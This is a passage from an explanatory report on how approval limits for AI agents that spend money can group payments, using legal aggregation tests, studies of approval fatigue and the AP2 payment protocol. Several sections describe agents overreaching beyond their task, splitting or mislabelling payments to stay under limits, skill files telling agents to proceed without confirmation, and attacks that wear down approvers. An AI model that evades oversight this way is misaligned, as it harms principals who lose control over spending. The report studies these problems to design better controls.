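This test excludes P4 and P5, as does asking what the agent would still buy if the company dropped the migration. It is less clear about removing the old hardware (P6). The new servers and the data transfer (P1 and P3) would be worth having even if the old machines stayed, but nobody would remove the old machines without first replacing them. If both parts must have independent utility to count separately, P6 belongs with P1 and P3. If only one part must, the agent can treat P1 and P3 as a finished project costing $4,300, and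 P6 starts a new total. A company that adopts the test has to specify which version it means.

#### The rules go, and the Supreme Court narrows the law

In February 2025, the Council on Environmental Quality withdrew all its NEPA regulations. In its guidance, the Council told agencies to write their own and to avoid the concept of cumulative effects. Three months later, the Supreme Court decided *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*.

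Seven Utah counties wanted an 88-mile railway to carry crude oil from the Uinta Basin to the national network. The Surface Transportation Board, which approves new railways, wrote an impact statement of more than 3,600 pages and approved the line in 2021. A federal appeals court overturned the approval, partly because the board had not properly assessed the extra drilling in Utah and refining on the Gulf Coast. The Supreme Court reversed the appeals court 8–0.

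Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that the board had to assess the railway but not separate projects that the railway might encourage. Arnold & Porter's *SCOTUS Issues a Course Correction on NEPA in Seven County* (2025) gives two independent reasons. The effects of drilling and refining were too remote because a separate project breaks the chain of causation. The board also had no power to regulate either activity.

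Distance alone doesn't exclude an effect. Legal Planet's *Implications of the Seven Counties Decision* (2025) points out that the Court distinguished effects that reach distant places directly from those that depend on somebody else's project. If the railway's construction muddied a river and killed fish many miles away, the board would have to consider that harm.

The main argument for the ruling is that a review with no clear boundary never ends. Every railway encourages some business, which encourages others, and opponents can always name an effect that the agency left out. According to the extracts in Rieders Travis' *Administrative Law-NEPA-Deference to Administration*, Kavanaugh wrote that the goal of the law is "to inform agency decision making, not to paralyze it". Construction had not begun more than three years after the board's approval. Kavanaugh also expected the agencies that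 regulate drilling and refining to review those activities.

Legal Planet's *A Critical Analysis of the Seven County Opinion* (2025) objects that other people's actions don't normally break the chain of causation if they are foreseeable. For example, a landlord who refuses to repair a tenant's lock may be liable for a later burglary. The railway's undisputed purpose was to expand oil production, so the extra drilling was foreseeable. Kranz and Perls add that other agencies may not review the effects the first agency leaves out. Most federal environmental laws regulate one source or one pollutant at a time, and some of the other projects may be exempt from review. Each agency could then assess its own part correctly without anyone assessing the whole.

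The Court left room for treating several projects as one if they are interrelated, close in time and place, and within the agency's authority. Legal Planet considers this exception necessary because agencies could otherwise segment projects freely, but expects it to cause confusion. The Court's example was a ski resort on federal land, where an earlier decision had endorsed reviewing the housing that would follow. The housing would have been on private land under state and local regulation, so the example doesn't fit the exception.

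For an approval limit, the objection about foreseeability is stronger than the argument about delay. Leaving out a foreseeable effect can defeat the purpose of the limit, while including it may require only one extra request, not hundreds of pages of analysis. Suppose an agent emails a $20 discount code to 10,000 customers. Sending the email costs almost nothing, and each discount depends on whether a customer uses the code. If the company didn't count effects that depend on other people's decisions, the agent would never need approval, even though the discounts could cost up to $200,000.

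Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for three of the eight justices, reached the same result as Kavanaugh on narrower grounds. She would have asked first whether the board had the authority to reject the railway because of harm from the products it carried. Since it didn't, the board didn't need to study that harm. Her question suits an approval limit better, because an approval request is useful only if the person who receives it can act on it. The principal can refuse to send the discount code, so the discounts should count. The estimate can be rough, since the cost passes $5,000 once 251 customers use the code.

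## What too many approval requests cost

Counting the discounts adds one approval request. A wide grouping rule can add far more. For example, the agent that makes routine purchases could send 40 requests a day if its total never resets. Each request delays a payment and takes somebody's time. It may also make that person read the next request less carefully, which would reduce safety.

Most of the evidence is about coding agents, which ask before they run a command or change a file. It comes from independent researchers and a company that sells such an agent, and it includes both records of what people did and what people say they do.

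### How often users say yes

Users of Claude Code accept 93% of its permission requests, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the share at 97%. Anthropic doesn't explain the difference, but the figures may cover different users or periods.

The same users reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents. A plan covers many calls, so people may look harder at one large request than at many small ones. But users can also reject a plan that isn't dangerous because they want a better one.

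Many users have chosen to see fewer requests. Anthropic reports that 62% have either used a mode that skips permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. Some of these users may be working in a sandbox, where fewer checks are reasonable. The others got so many requests that they turned them off.

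A different rule for what needs approval can eliminate most requests without turning approval off. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut permission requests by 84% in the company's internal use, so the number of requests depends strongly on what counts as one action. The figure doesn't show whether people read the remaining requests more carefully, or whether any of the eliminated ones mattered.

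Anthropic's study of agent autonomy found that experienced users let the agent proceed without approval more often than new users, but also interrupt it more often. They may be supervising the agent generally instead of approving each step, which is sensible for code they can still correct. This works less well for payments, because interrupting the agent after a transfer doesn't bring the money back.

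In responses to a US government consultation, Perplexity and Anthropic both described approval fatigue as a core vulnerability, and Microsoft argued that only higher-impact or uncertain actions should go to a person. These are opinions from companies that make agents, and their products are more attractive when they interrupt less.

### Two readings of a high approval rate

A user who approves 97% of requests may be clicking without reading. The user may also be reading every request and finding that nearly all of them are fine. Let h be the share of requests that the user ought to refuse, and let p be the chance that the user refuses one of those. If the user approves all the harmless requests, the approval rate is

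1 − hp.

The approval rate is 97% if 3% of requests are bad and the user refuses all of them, but also if 20% are bad and the user refuses only 15% of those. The rate alone doesn't show whether a reviewer is perfect or very poor, just as the small share of currency reports that investigators open doesn't show how many contained something useful.

To tell the two readings apart, a company needs to know which requests were bad. It could have independent reviewers judge a random sample of past requests, including approved ones, with access to the full history. Or it could plant known bad requests and count how many of them the approvers refuse. To find out whether approvers also get worse as they handle more requests, it would have to plant the bad ones at random points in the day.

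### Planted dangerous commands

Anthropic used the second method. It hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated but not what the study measured. Once in each session, the text of a permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, which never ran.

Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused the dangerous command. They refused about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic compared the testers with *auto mode*, in which a model checks each call in place of the user. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands, and its rate didn't change with the length of the session.

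This is much better evidence of inattention than the approval rate, because the testers should have refused every planted command. The exact percentages may still be lower than they would be in ordinary work. The testers had less reason to be careful because they were in an environment built for the study, with none of their own files at risk. Anthropic was also using the results to support its decision to make auto mode the default for most individual and team subscribers.

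The fall from 17% to 5% is weaker evidence that requests tire people out, because Anthropic doesn't say whether it placed the dangerous command at random. If it didn't, the testers who had already seen 50 requests may have been those who approved fastest. Even early in a session, the testers let through about five in six dangerous commands, so fatigue can explain only part of the problem, and asking less often would not by itself have made them good reviewers.

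Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged, using a model to grade each one for harm. Of the sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a serious harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

Auto mode still requires counting, because it returns to manual approval after blocking three actions in a row or twenty in a session. Its designers therefore chose to count blocked actions in the same session together, even if they have nothing else in common.

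### Fewer requests in an independent test

An independent experiment gives less support to the idea that fewer requests lead to better decisions. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people without a software background supervise a simulated agent through a day of 18 actions. Eleven actions were part of the assigned task, and the other seven went beyond it ("overreach"), such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

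The first group approved or refused each action one by one. In the second group, a model let eight harmless actions through and sent the other ten, including every action that overreached, to the participant. The third group first set a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money.

| Design | Requests per person | Overreach blocked | Overreach requests that people approved | Time spent on decisions and rules |
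|---|---|---|---|---|
| A person decides every action | 18.0 | 59.6% | 40.3% | 142 seconds |
| A model handles some actions | 10.0 | 53.9% | 46.1% | 120 seconds |
| The user's own rules | 10.9 | 39.6% | 66.8% | 129 seconds |

The second group did slightly worse than the first, even though it saw little more than half as many requests and seven out of ten of them concerned overreach. This suggests that attention doesn't depend mainly on the number of requests. The third group did worst, and its difference from the first group (about 20 percentage points after adjustment) is unlikely to be due to chance.

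People in the third group had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which postponed the decision. When the requests arrived, they approved two thirds of the overreach. Yan can't say why, partly because these participants saw only the requests their own rules triggered.

The experiment isn't a fair test of fatigue, because eighteen decisions in about two minutes may be too few to tire anyone. Overreach also isn't necessarily harmful. In the group that decided everything, 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, and many may have thought it was a good idea. In Anthropic's test, by contrast, a careful tester had no good reason to say yes.

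Participants in all three groups reported similarly high levels of control, although they blocked very different amounts of overreach. A company therefore shouldn't rely on asking its reviewers whether they feel in control.

### What people say they do

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 others. The 107 who answered the questions about permissions could choose more than one answer: 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim them, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time.

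One interviewee noticed that the agent kept asking for similar permissions and said, "after that, I stopped caring". Another complained of having to click something every ten seconds, which defeated the point of working faster. Time pressure also kept people from reading requests they would otherwise have read.

These are self-reports, mostly from people the researchers reached through professional contacts and social media. People may not notice how carelessly they read, so the true decline could be larger. The survey can't show how many bad requests anyone approved. But the reported decline is more believable because it fits earlier research on computer security warnings that Salerno and colleagues cite. That research, which includes a study with brain scans, eye tracking and field experiments, found that people pay less attention to a warning after seeing it repeatedly.

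The survey also suggests that people don't spread their attention evenly. Of the respondents, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain wider privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. If these answers are accurate, people may still notice a risky request among a hundred routine ones, provided it looks risky.

When a running total triggers an approval request, the request often doesn't show what the total covers. The request for P3, for example, concerns a $1,900 data transfer, and the principal can't tell from that payment how much the migration has cost so far. The company could show the total and the payments behind it, much as one screen in Hossain and colleagues' experiment stated the combined consequence, but that helps only if the payments belong together. If the list mixes servers, catering and finance software, the principal has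 more to read but no description of anything they could sensibly approve or refuse.

Salerno and colleagues warn software makers not to treat repeated approval as a lasting preference, because people may approve requests when they are tired or facing a deadline. Suppose a company plans to raise an agent's limit after, say, 50 approvals in a row. If people approve nearly everything, the agent would get the higher limit whether or not anyone had checked its work.

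### Instructions not to ask

Some people write agent instructions that remove approval requests for everyone who uses them. A *skill* is a reusable set of instructions that an agent loads when a task calls for it. In *When Skills Tell Agents Not to Ask*, Sanko and Tian (2026) examined 1.53 million English skills from public GitHub repositories. They estimate that about one in 17, or 88,000, contains a directive that loosens human oversight, such as an instruction to proceed without confirmation or to run a command with an option that skips all questions.

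Most of these directives (70.1%) apply without conditions. They are also more common in skills that can do more damage. Among skills with the same amount of wording about oversight, those that run shell code, install packages or use administrator rights have 1.7 to 1.8 times the odds of containing such a directive.

The number of skills is only approximate. Sanko and Tian trained a program to find the directives and checked it against 400 passages labelled by hand. About 30% of its flags were wrong, and it missed about 39% of the real directives. In a larger hand-labelled sample, 36.4% of passages tightened oversight and 13.3% loosened it, so authors who write about approval ask for it more often than they waive it.

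The text of a skill doesn't show why somebody wrote it. An author may have been tired of clicking, or may have intended the skill for automatic jobs with nobody present to answer requests. The study is therefore weak evidence of fatigue. It is good evidence that one person's decision can spread widely, because among families of similar skills that contain loosening directives, 2.4% account for half of all copies. A user who never had too many approval requests can lose the useful ones by copying somebody else's file.

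Software outside the agent can enforce an approval limit by stopping a payment, even if a skill includes an instruction to continue without asking. But if the limit is only a sentence in the agent's instructions, the skill contradicts it, and the agent may follow either one.

### When asking more catches less

As an invented example, suppose a narrow grouping rule produces ten requests a day, one of which contains a problem, and the principal has a 90% chance of noticing it. A wider rule includes a second problem that the narrow rule missed, so two requests a day now contain problems, but it produces 100 requests in total, and the chance of noticing each problem falls to 30%. The principal then catches an average of 0.6 problems a day (2 × 0.3), down from 0.9, even though the agent asks about more of them.

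In general, if m of the n requests matter and the chance of noticing each one is p(n), the principal catches m·p(n) problems on average. In the example, the wider rule is better only if the chance of noticing stays above 45%.

The argument assumes that people give each request less attention as the number of requests rises, and limited time is one reason to expect this. A principal with ten minutes a day could spend about 39 seconds on each of ten requests, as Hossain and colleagues' volunteers did with the full history, but would have only six seconds for each of 100. An attacker could exploit this, and researchers at Google DeepMind expect attacks designed to wear down the people who approve an agent's actions.

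The studies support the assumed decline better than the assumed numbers. Anthropic's test suggests a decline and the survey reports one, but Yan's short experiment doesn't show one. None of them supports a starting chance of 90%. We can repeat the calculation with Anthropic's figures, supposing that people catch 17% of problems in the first 50 requests of the day and 5% after that. If a problem is equally likely to appear anywhere among 100 requests, the average chance of catching it is 11%.

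| Case | Requests | Requests that matter | Chance of noticing each | Problems caught on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow rule, invented figures | 10 | 1 | 90% | 0.9 |
| Wide rule, invented figures | 100 | 2 | 30% | 0.6 |
| Narrow rule, figures from the test | 10 | 1 | 17% | 0.17 |
| Wide rule, figures from the test | 100 | 2 | 11% | 0.22 |
| Wide rule that adds nothing important, figures from the test | 100 | 1 | 11% | 0.11 |

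Even with the measured fall in attention, reviewers catch slightly more problems under the wider rule than under the narrow one, because they are asked about twice as many. If all the extra requests were about harmless acts, any fall in attention would make reviewers catch fewer problems and reduce safety. A wider rule may still be worth having if it also covers important acts that the narrow one misses. The company has to know how many such acts the wider rule would add, and it can't work that out from the approval rate.

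The calculation also uses results from people reviewing single commands. Researchers have rarely varied the rule for grouping actions. Yan's three designs all treated each action separately, and Anthropic's sandboxing figure measures the number of requests, not the problems people caught.

*When Should Users Check?* (2025) compares checks during a task with a single check at the end. Its researchers considered the single check the usual practice, though most products in Wang and colleagues' later survey pause during the task. Salerno and colleagues report that the 48 participants preferred the intermediate checks, and add that without them one early error can spread and force the user to start again. A single request at the end therefore doesn't always save the user work. But the participants' preference doesn't show that people catch more problems with intermediate checks, and the experiment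 varied when the agent asked, not which acts it added together.

In a direct test, researchers would give every reviewer the same payments and randomly assign a rule for grouping them, such as one total per payment, per day or per project. Some of the payments would be for a project that the reviewer had reason to stop, but each would be too small to attract attention on its own. The researchers would record whether each rule produced a request before most of the project's money had been spent, whether the reviewer refused it, and how long it took to review all the requests. The test would need to run for several weeks, because reviewers who read requests carefully at first may click through them by the end of the month.

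## Combining grouping rules and doing without them

A company can use several grouping rules at once by keeping separate totals, such as one per project, one per supplier and one per day, and deciding how they combine. It can also use controls that depend less on adding up payments. Either way, people may read each approval request less carefully when they receive more of them.

### When any total passes the limit, or all of them

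Suppose the company keeps totals by purpose, by supplier and over a rolling 24 hours, each with a $5,000 limit.

| Rule | Payments that need a request |
|---|---|
| Purpose | P3, P6 |
| Supplier | P5 |
| Rolling 24 hours | P4 |
| Any of the three | P3, P4, P5, P6 |
| One total for payments that share both purpose and supplier | None |

If the agent asks whenever any total passes $5,000, it can avoid a request only by staying within all three limits. Adding a rule can therefore close gaps and add requests, but never open a gap or remove a request. In this week, two of the four requests are about the catering and the support renewal, and a single total for the week would have led to the same four.

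Setting a different limit for each grouping rule can reduce the unnecessary requests. If the company keeps the $5,000 limit for each project but allows $10,000 per supplier and per 24 hours, the agent asks only at P3 and P6. The higher limits don't trigger any requests because the largest supplier total is $7,500 and the largest 24-hour total is $5,400. They still help if the agent mislabels its purchases, because it can't spend more than $10,000 in 24 hours without asking. But they wouldn't catch the $8,200 migration if the agent gave each migration payment a different label.

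A company could instead add payments together only if they share both a purpose and a supplier. The largest group is then P1 and P2, which total $4,700, so the agent never asks for approval. This rule has all the gaps of both grouping by purpose and grouping by supplier. It suits a principal worried about one supplier overcharging on one project, but not one who cares about the whole project.

Another version keeps the two totals separate, and the agent asks for approval only when both exceed the limit. This version also produces no requests that week, but it is slightly stricter. Suppose supplier A sends another migration bill, for $200, on Friday afternoon. The migration total would be $8,400 and A's total $7,700, so the agent would ask. It would not ask under a rule that counts only payments sharing both features, because those would total $4,900.

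Zhou and Zhang describe a research system, Bounded Agents, that combines several kinds of limit. It tracks a session's history, scope and budget, and rejects prohibited combinations of actions. Its guarantee assumes that the restrictions are adequate and that the system decides on one action at a time. Without the second assumption, two calls could pass at the same moment, as they can when agents share a budget without reserving money first.

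### Several limits in one payment protocol

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is an open standard for purchases by AI agents. Google created it, and the FIDO Alliance, an industry standards body, is taking over work on the specification. *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes version 0.2, in which a user can sign an *open mandate* that lets an agent buy something while the user is away. The mandate limits what the agent may do. When the agent finds a suitable purchase, it signs a *closed mandate* for that purchase and presents both mandates.

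A Payment Mandate governs the money, and can combine the following limits.

| Limit | What it restricts |
|---|---|
| Amount range | The size of each payment |
| Budget | The total of all payments under the mandate |
| Recurrence | How often the agent may pay, and how many times |
| Payees | Which merchants may receive money |
| Instruments | Which cards or accounts the agent may use |
| Execution dates | The earliest and latest dates for a payment |

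A payment has to satisfy every limit in the mandate, and one that clearly breaks any of them fails. If the service checking the mandate can't tell whether a payment satisfies the limits, it can return an error that brings the user back to approve the purchase directly.

Somebody outside the agent has to keep the running total for the budget. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* makes the *credential provider*, such as a digital wallet, and any participating payment network responsible for checking the payment limits. Before approving a payment, they must add its amount to what the agent has already spent under the mandate. This total covers only one mandate, so a user who signs two mandates for $5,000 each allows $10,000. If a mandate lists cards from two wallets, the wallets have to share a total, or each might allow the full budget.

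The documentation is also unclear about units. It defines the amount range in cents but gives 100.50 as an example. Its example budget is 1000.00, and it doesn't specify whether this is in dollars or cents. A developer who guesses wrong could set a limit a hundred times too high or too low.

A Checkout Mandate governs what the agent buys. Its line-item rule lists acceptable items and quantities. In the documentation's example, the user wants one pair of shoes, in red or blue, and one pair of socks. An order fails if it includes both colours of shoes or no socks. The rule doesn't support splitting the list between orders, so an agent that found the shoes in one shop and the socks in another couldn't use it. The documentation leaves this to later extensions, which would also need a way to prevent duplicate orders.

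The migration consists of four orders from three suppliers. The company could sign one Payment Mandate with a $9,000 budget for suppliers A, B and D, but one line-item list couldn't cover all four orders. The company would have to either sign a separate Checkout Mandate for each order or leave out the line-item rule and rely on the other limits.

AP2 also has a rule meant to stop an agent from using one mandate for several different purchases. After presenting a mandate, the agent must not present another until it has a receipt rejecting the first. But the agent has to obey this rule itself, so the documentation suggests that ordinary software outside the language model check each closed mandate before signing it. Wallets and networks may also reject overlapping mandates, but they don't have to.

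Zheng and colleagues outline how their limit on changed payments might work with AP2, but they haven't built or tested the combination. AP2's sample programs use simulated payment providers. They help developers learn the protocol but don't show how well its limits suit agents' actual purchases.

### Weighing time, place, cause and intention

English insurance law has a test that combines several grouping keys without requiring any particular one. It comes from a dispute over four airliners that members of the Popular Front for the Liberation of Palestine hijacked in September 1970, three on one day and the fourth three days later. The hijackers blew up one in Cairo soon after it landed. They held the other three at Dawson's Field, an airstrip in Jordan, while they demanded the release of prisoners, and blew them up together on 12 September.

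The insurers' reinsurance contracts added together losses "arising out of one event". The insurers and their reinsurers asked a barrister to decide which aircraft losses should be added together. Kerr (1972) decided in *Dawson's Field and Cairo Excess Loss Reinsurances* that the destruction of the three aircraft at Dawson's Field was one event, but that the loss in Cairo was separate.

Kerr grouped the three aircraft at Dawson's Field because the hijackers made a single decision to destroy them, in one place and within minutes. A shared plan to seize the aircraft didn't determine the result. He left out the Cairo aircraft, even though the hijackers had planned to seize it on the same day as two of the others. The group did include an aircraft they decided to seize only after a failed hijacking in London led to the arrest of one of their members.

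Field (2013), in *Aioi Nissay Dowa Insurance Company Ltd v Heraldglen Ltd & Ors*, sets out Kerr's test and its later history. The test is how far an informed observer would see the losses as united by cause, place, time and the purposes of the people responsible. English lawyers call these four factors the *unities*. Kerr accepted that the observer's answer "must be subjective".

Later judges applied the test to Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990. Iraqi forces captured 15 Kuwait Airways aircraft at the airport and flew 14 of them to Iraq within a week. They took the last one later because it wasn't airworthy at first. One judge counted all 15 as one occurrence, partly because the airline had lost control of them all on the day of the invasion. The invasion also trapped a British Airways aircraft in Kuwait, but it was destroyed about five months later, during the war to expel Iraq. According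 to Mondaq's *Murray Arnold Campbell Scott v The Copenhagen Reinsurance Company (UK) Limited*, another judge treated this as a separate loss because it had a different time and cause.

The September 11 attacks also led to different answers in England. Field describes an arbitration in which the tribunal found two events, because hijackers had seized two aircraft and a conspiracy can't be an event. The tribunal noted that the American court had found one occurrence under a much broader definition. But Pauline Rozario, a consultant at the law firm Fenchurch Law, describes a later English case about people who became ill after breathing dust from the site. The court agreed with arbitrators who had treated the attack as one event. The two decisions don't strictly conflict, because the later dispute was about whether the illnesses arose from the attack. Even so, an insurer could not have predicted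 both decisions knowing only that the test was the unities.

The event also has to be close enough to the losses, a requirement that Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *WTC and aggregation* (2016) lists along with causation. This requirement became important in Covid-19 disputes. Various Eateries, a restaurant group, lost at least £16 million, according to *Various Eateries* (2024) by Mishcon de Reya, the law firm that represented it. The group's policy paid at most £2.5 million for losses connected with "a single occurrence", according to Simmons & Simmons' *Covid Business Interruption Disputes*.

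The insurer, Allianz, argued that all the losses came from one occurrence, the first human infections in Wuhan. The restaurant group wanted a separate limit for each restaurant. In October 2022 the Commercial Court identified a small number of occurrences, each with its own limit, according to the law firm DAC Beachcroft. Both sides appealed, and the Court of Appeal dismissed both appeals in January 2024. Clarke Willmott's *One loss or more?* (2024) says the ruling clearly endorsed the first judge's analysis. But Bird & Bird's *Various Eateries Trading Ltd v Allianz Insurance plc* reports that Lord Justice Males, who gave the main judgment, would himself have counted the virus's arrival in the UK as a single occurrence.

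Applied to an approval limit, such a test would stop an agent from taking a payment out of a group just by waiting a day or changing supplier, but nobody can calculate the result in advance. P1 and P2 have the same supplier, day and purpose, so almost anyone would count them together. P3 came the next morning from a different supplier, so reviewers could disagree about including it. If a reviewer includes it, the total rises from $4,700 to $6,600 and the agent has to ask. Otherwise, the agent may never ask about the migration.

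Courts can also take years to decide, but an agent needs an answer before it pays. The company could still use the unities when a person has time to consider them, for example when an employee asks to remove a payment from a project's total.

### Review in proportion to size

Random selection avoids the need to group payments. Reviewing payments in proportion to their size is the only way to remove every advantage from splitting or merging them. If a payment's size calls for a tenth of a review, which nobody can carry out, a company can give it a one-in-ten chance of a full review.

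Suppose each payment's chance of review is its amount divided by $5,000, up to a maximum of 100%, with a separate random draw for each payment. A payment of $5,000 is then certain to get a review. If the agent splits it into ten payments of $500, the average number of reviews is still one, but the chance of at least one is

1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.65.

In about 35% of cases, nobody reviews any of the ten payments. In about 26%, somebody reviews two or more, which offsets the cases with none. Splitting therefore removes the certainty of review without reducing the average number of reviews.

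Auditors can avoid this with *dollar-unit sampling*. They place the dollars in order, choose a random starting point within the first 5,000, and select every 5,000th dollar from there. They examine every payment that contains a selected dollar. Any 5,000 consecutive dollars contain exactly one selected dollar, so auditors always review exactly one of ten consecutive $500 payments.

The six payments total $12,200, so this method selects two of them 56% of the time and three of them 44% of the time. The first $5,000 went to the migration, so the first selection is always P1, P2 or P3. The principal therefore has a chance to notice the project by Tuesday morning. But the method also has an 80% chance of selecting the catering or the support renewal. It doesn't use the purpose of a payment, so it can't leave out unrelated ones.

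The method keeps approval requests infrequent for routine work. The agent that makes 40 purchases of $150 a day would ask for approval 1.2 times a day on average, compared with seven times under a daily total with a $5,000 limit.

The reviewer may learn very little from the selected payment. If the agent splits a $5,000 purchase into 50 payments, the reviewer sees one payment of $100. The company therefore has to show related payments too, which requires some way to find them. A small payment that does serious harm will also usually go unreviewed, since a $50 payment to a fraudster has only a 1% chance of selection.

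Selecting dollars at a regular interval can skew the sample if the interval matches a pattern in the agent's spending. Suppose the agent alternates between spending $2,500 on a project and $2,500 on routine supplies, and the interval matches that cycle. If the first selected dollar falls in a project payment, every later one does too. If it falls in a supplies payment, no reviewer ever sees a project payment, however much the project costs.

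An agent could also learn from one selection roughly where the next will fall, and place a harmless purchase there. To prevent this, the company could choose a new random dollar in each block of $5,000. But if ten payments of $500 began in one block and ended in the next, two of them could be selected for review, or none. Auditors normally work with completed records, and researchers don't seem to have tested the method for choosing which of an agent's payments need approval.

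### Approving a named scope

An agent can also state in its request what the approval would cover. It could ask, for example, to spend up to $9,000 on the migration, with suppliers A, B and D, by Friday. The principal then sets the unit for this piece of work, so the company doesn't have to choose one rule that suits every project. As with an approved plan, the agent asks before P1. The approval also has clear limits, so it wouldn't cover a later invoice for $50,000.

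People may consider such requests more carefully, since users of Claude Code reject a much larger share of plans than of single permission requests. AP2's open mandates work similarly. The agent must repeat back what it thinks the user wants, and the user confirms it before leaving. AP2 also recommends that the mandate expire as soon as the task allows.

The software still has to decide which payments count toward the approval limit. If it can check only the supplier, the amount and the date, it will count the support renewal (P5) because that payment also goes to supplier A. P5 would bring the total to $9,400, so the agent would have to ask about it. If the renewal cost $2,000 instead of $2,800, the total would be $8,600 and the payment would go through. The agent would then have to ask about P6, which does belong to the migration.

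Approving an exact description of the operation avoids this problem. Zhou and Zhang describe SUDP, a system that ties the user's approval to a standard description of an operation. A separate custodian holds the credentials and carries out only an operation that matches the description. This works for "pay supplier B $1,900" but not for "pay for the migration", which software can't match exactly to an operation.

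Zheng and colleagues tested a broader approval with wallet software from MetaMask. The payer approved eight payments in advance and allowed up to two changes of recipient. This gave 37 possible plans: one with no changes, eight with one change and 28 with two. The software completed all 37 with no further approval requests.

The same approval can save the principal many later requests but leave most of the money at risk. If an attacker controls the agent and the software can't verify which plan is current, a cap on the amount sent to alternative recipients could still let up to 75% of the money go to the wrong recipients. Limiting the number of such payments reduced this to 65%. These are worst cases from one local test of the wallet software, which did not examine how an AI agent behaves.

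The agent usually writes the request, just as it usually writes a plan, so it may ask for more than it needs. An independent cost estimate would help.

### Delays and reversible steps

A delay gives a reviewer time to stop an action after the agent has started it. Suppose the company holds each payment for 24 hours, and P3 takes the migration total past $5,000 at 10:00 on Tuesday. P1 left the account an hour earlier, but a reviewer can still stop P2 and P3, which total $4,200. With a 48-hour hold, the reviewer could stop all three.

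The reviewer can group the waiting payments by supplier, project or budget after seeing them, so the company doesn't have to choose the right key in advance. But the hold has to be long enough for the reviewer to see related payments together. By Friday, when the agent makes P6, even the 48-hour hold has released the other migration payments. If the company held everything until Friday afternoon, the principal could see all six payments together, but the agent would have no servers to move the data to until then.

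Holding only the largest payments can be a reasonable compromise. In Zheng and colleagues' four-payment example, the worst case falls from 16 units to 8 if the 12-unit payment can wait until the software has verified the current plan.

A delay helps only if cancelling a payment stops it. Zheng and colleagues cite CheckIssuing, a service that issues cheques for companies. A cheque cancelled there can still be deposited unless the bank separately stops it. They also cite an audit of the City University of New York, which lost $544 because somebody cashed the original cheque before the university stopped it. The sum is small, but an agent that replaces hundreds of payments could repeat the mistake many times.

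Some actions are easier to reverse than payments. The company could keep every deleted file for 30 days before removing it permanently. Suppose an agent deletes the three backups of an old system on days 0, 20 and 40. By day 40 the first is gone, but the company can still recover the other two, the last of them until day 70. This gives somebody time to notice the whole sequence, even though each deletion looked harmless. A similar delay doesn't help once customer records have been sent to another firm, because the company can't undo the disclosure.

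Circumstances may also change during a delay. Zhou and Zhang point out that a changed contact or a withdrawn approval can invalidate a message waiting to be sent. A change to a supplier's bank details can do the same to a payment, so the software should recheck the conditions before releasing it.

Developers of AI systems also review whole sequences of an agent's actions afterwards to find problems that no single action reveals. But nobody seems to have tested how often reviewers notice a split project before a hold ends. The result would depend partly on what happens when nobody responds. If the company pays unless somebody objects, an inattentive reviewer lets everything through. If it pays only when somebody agrees, every payment needs approval again, although the reviewer can approve several at once.
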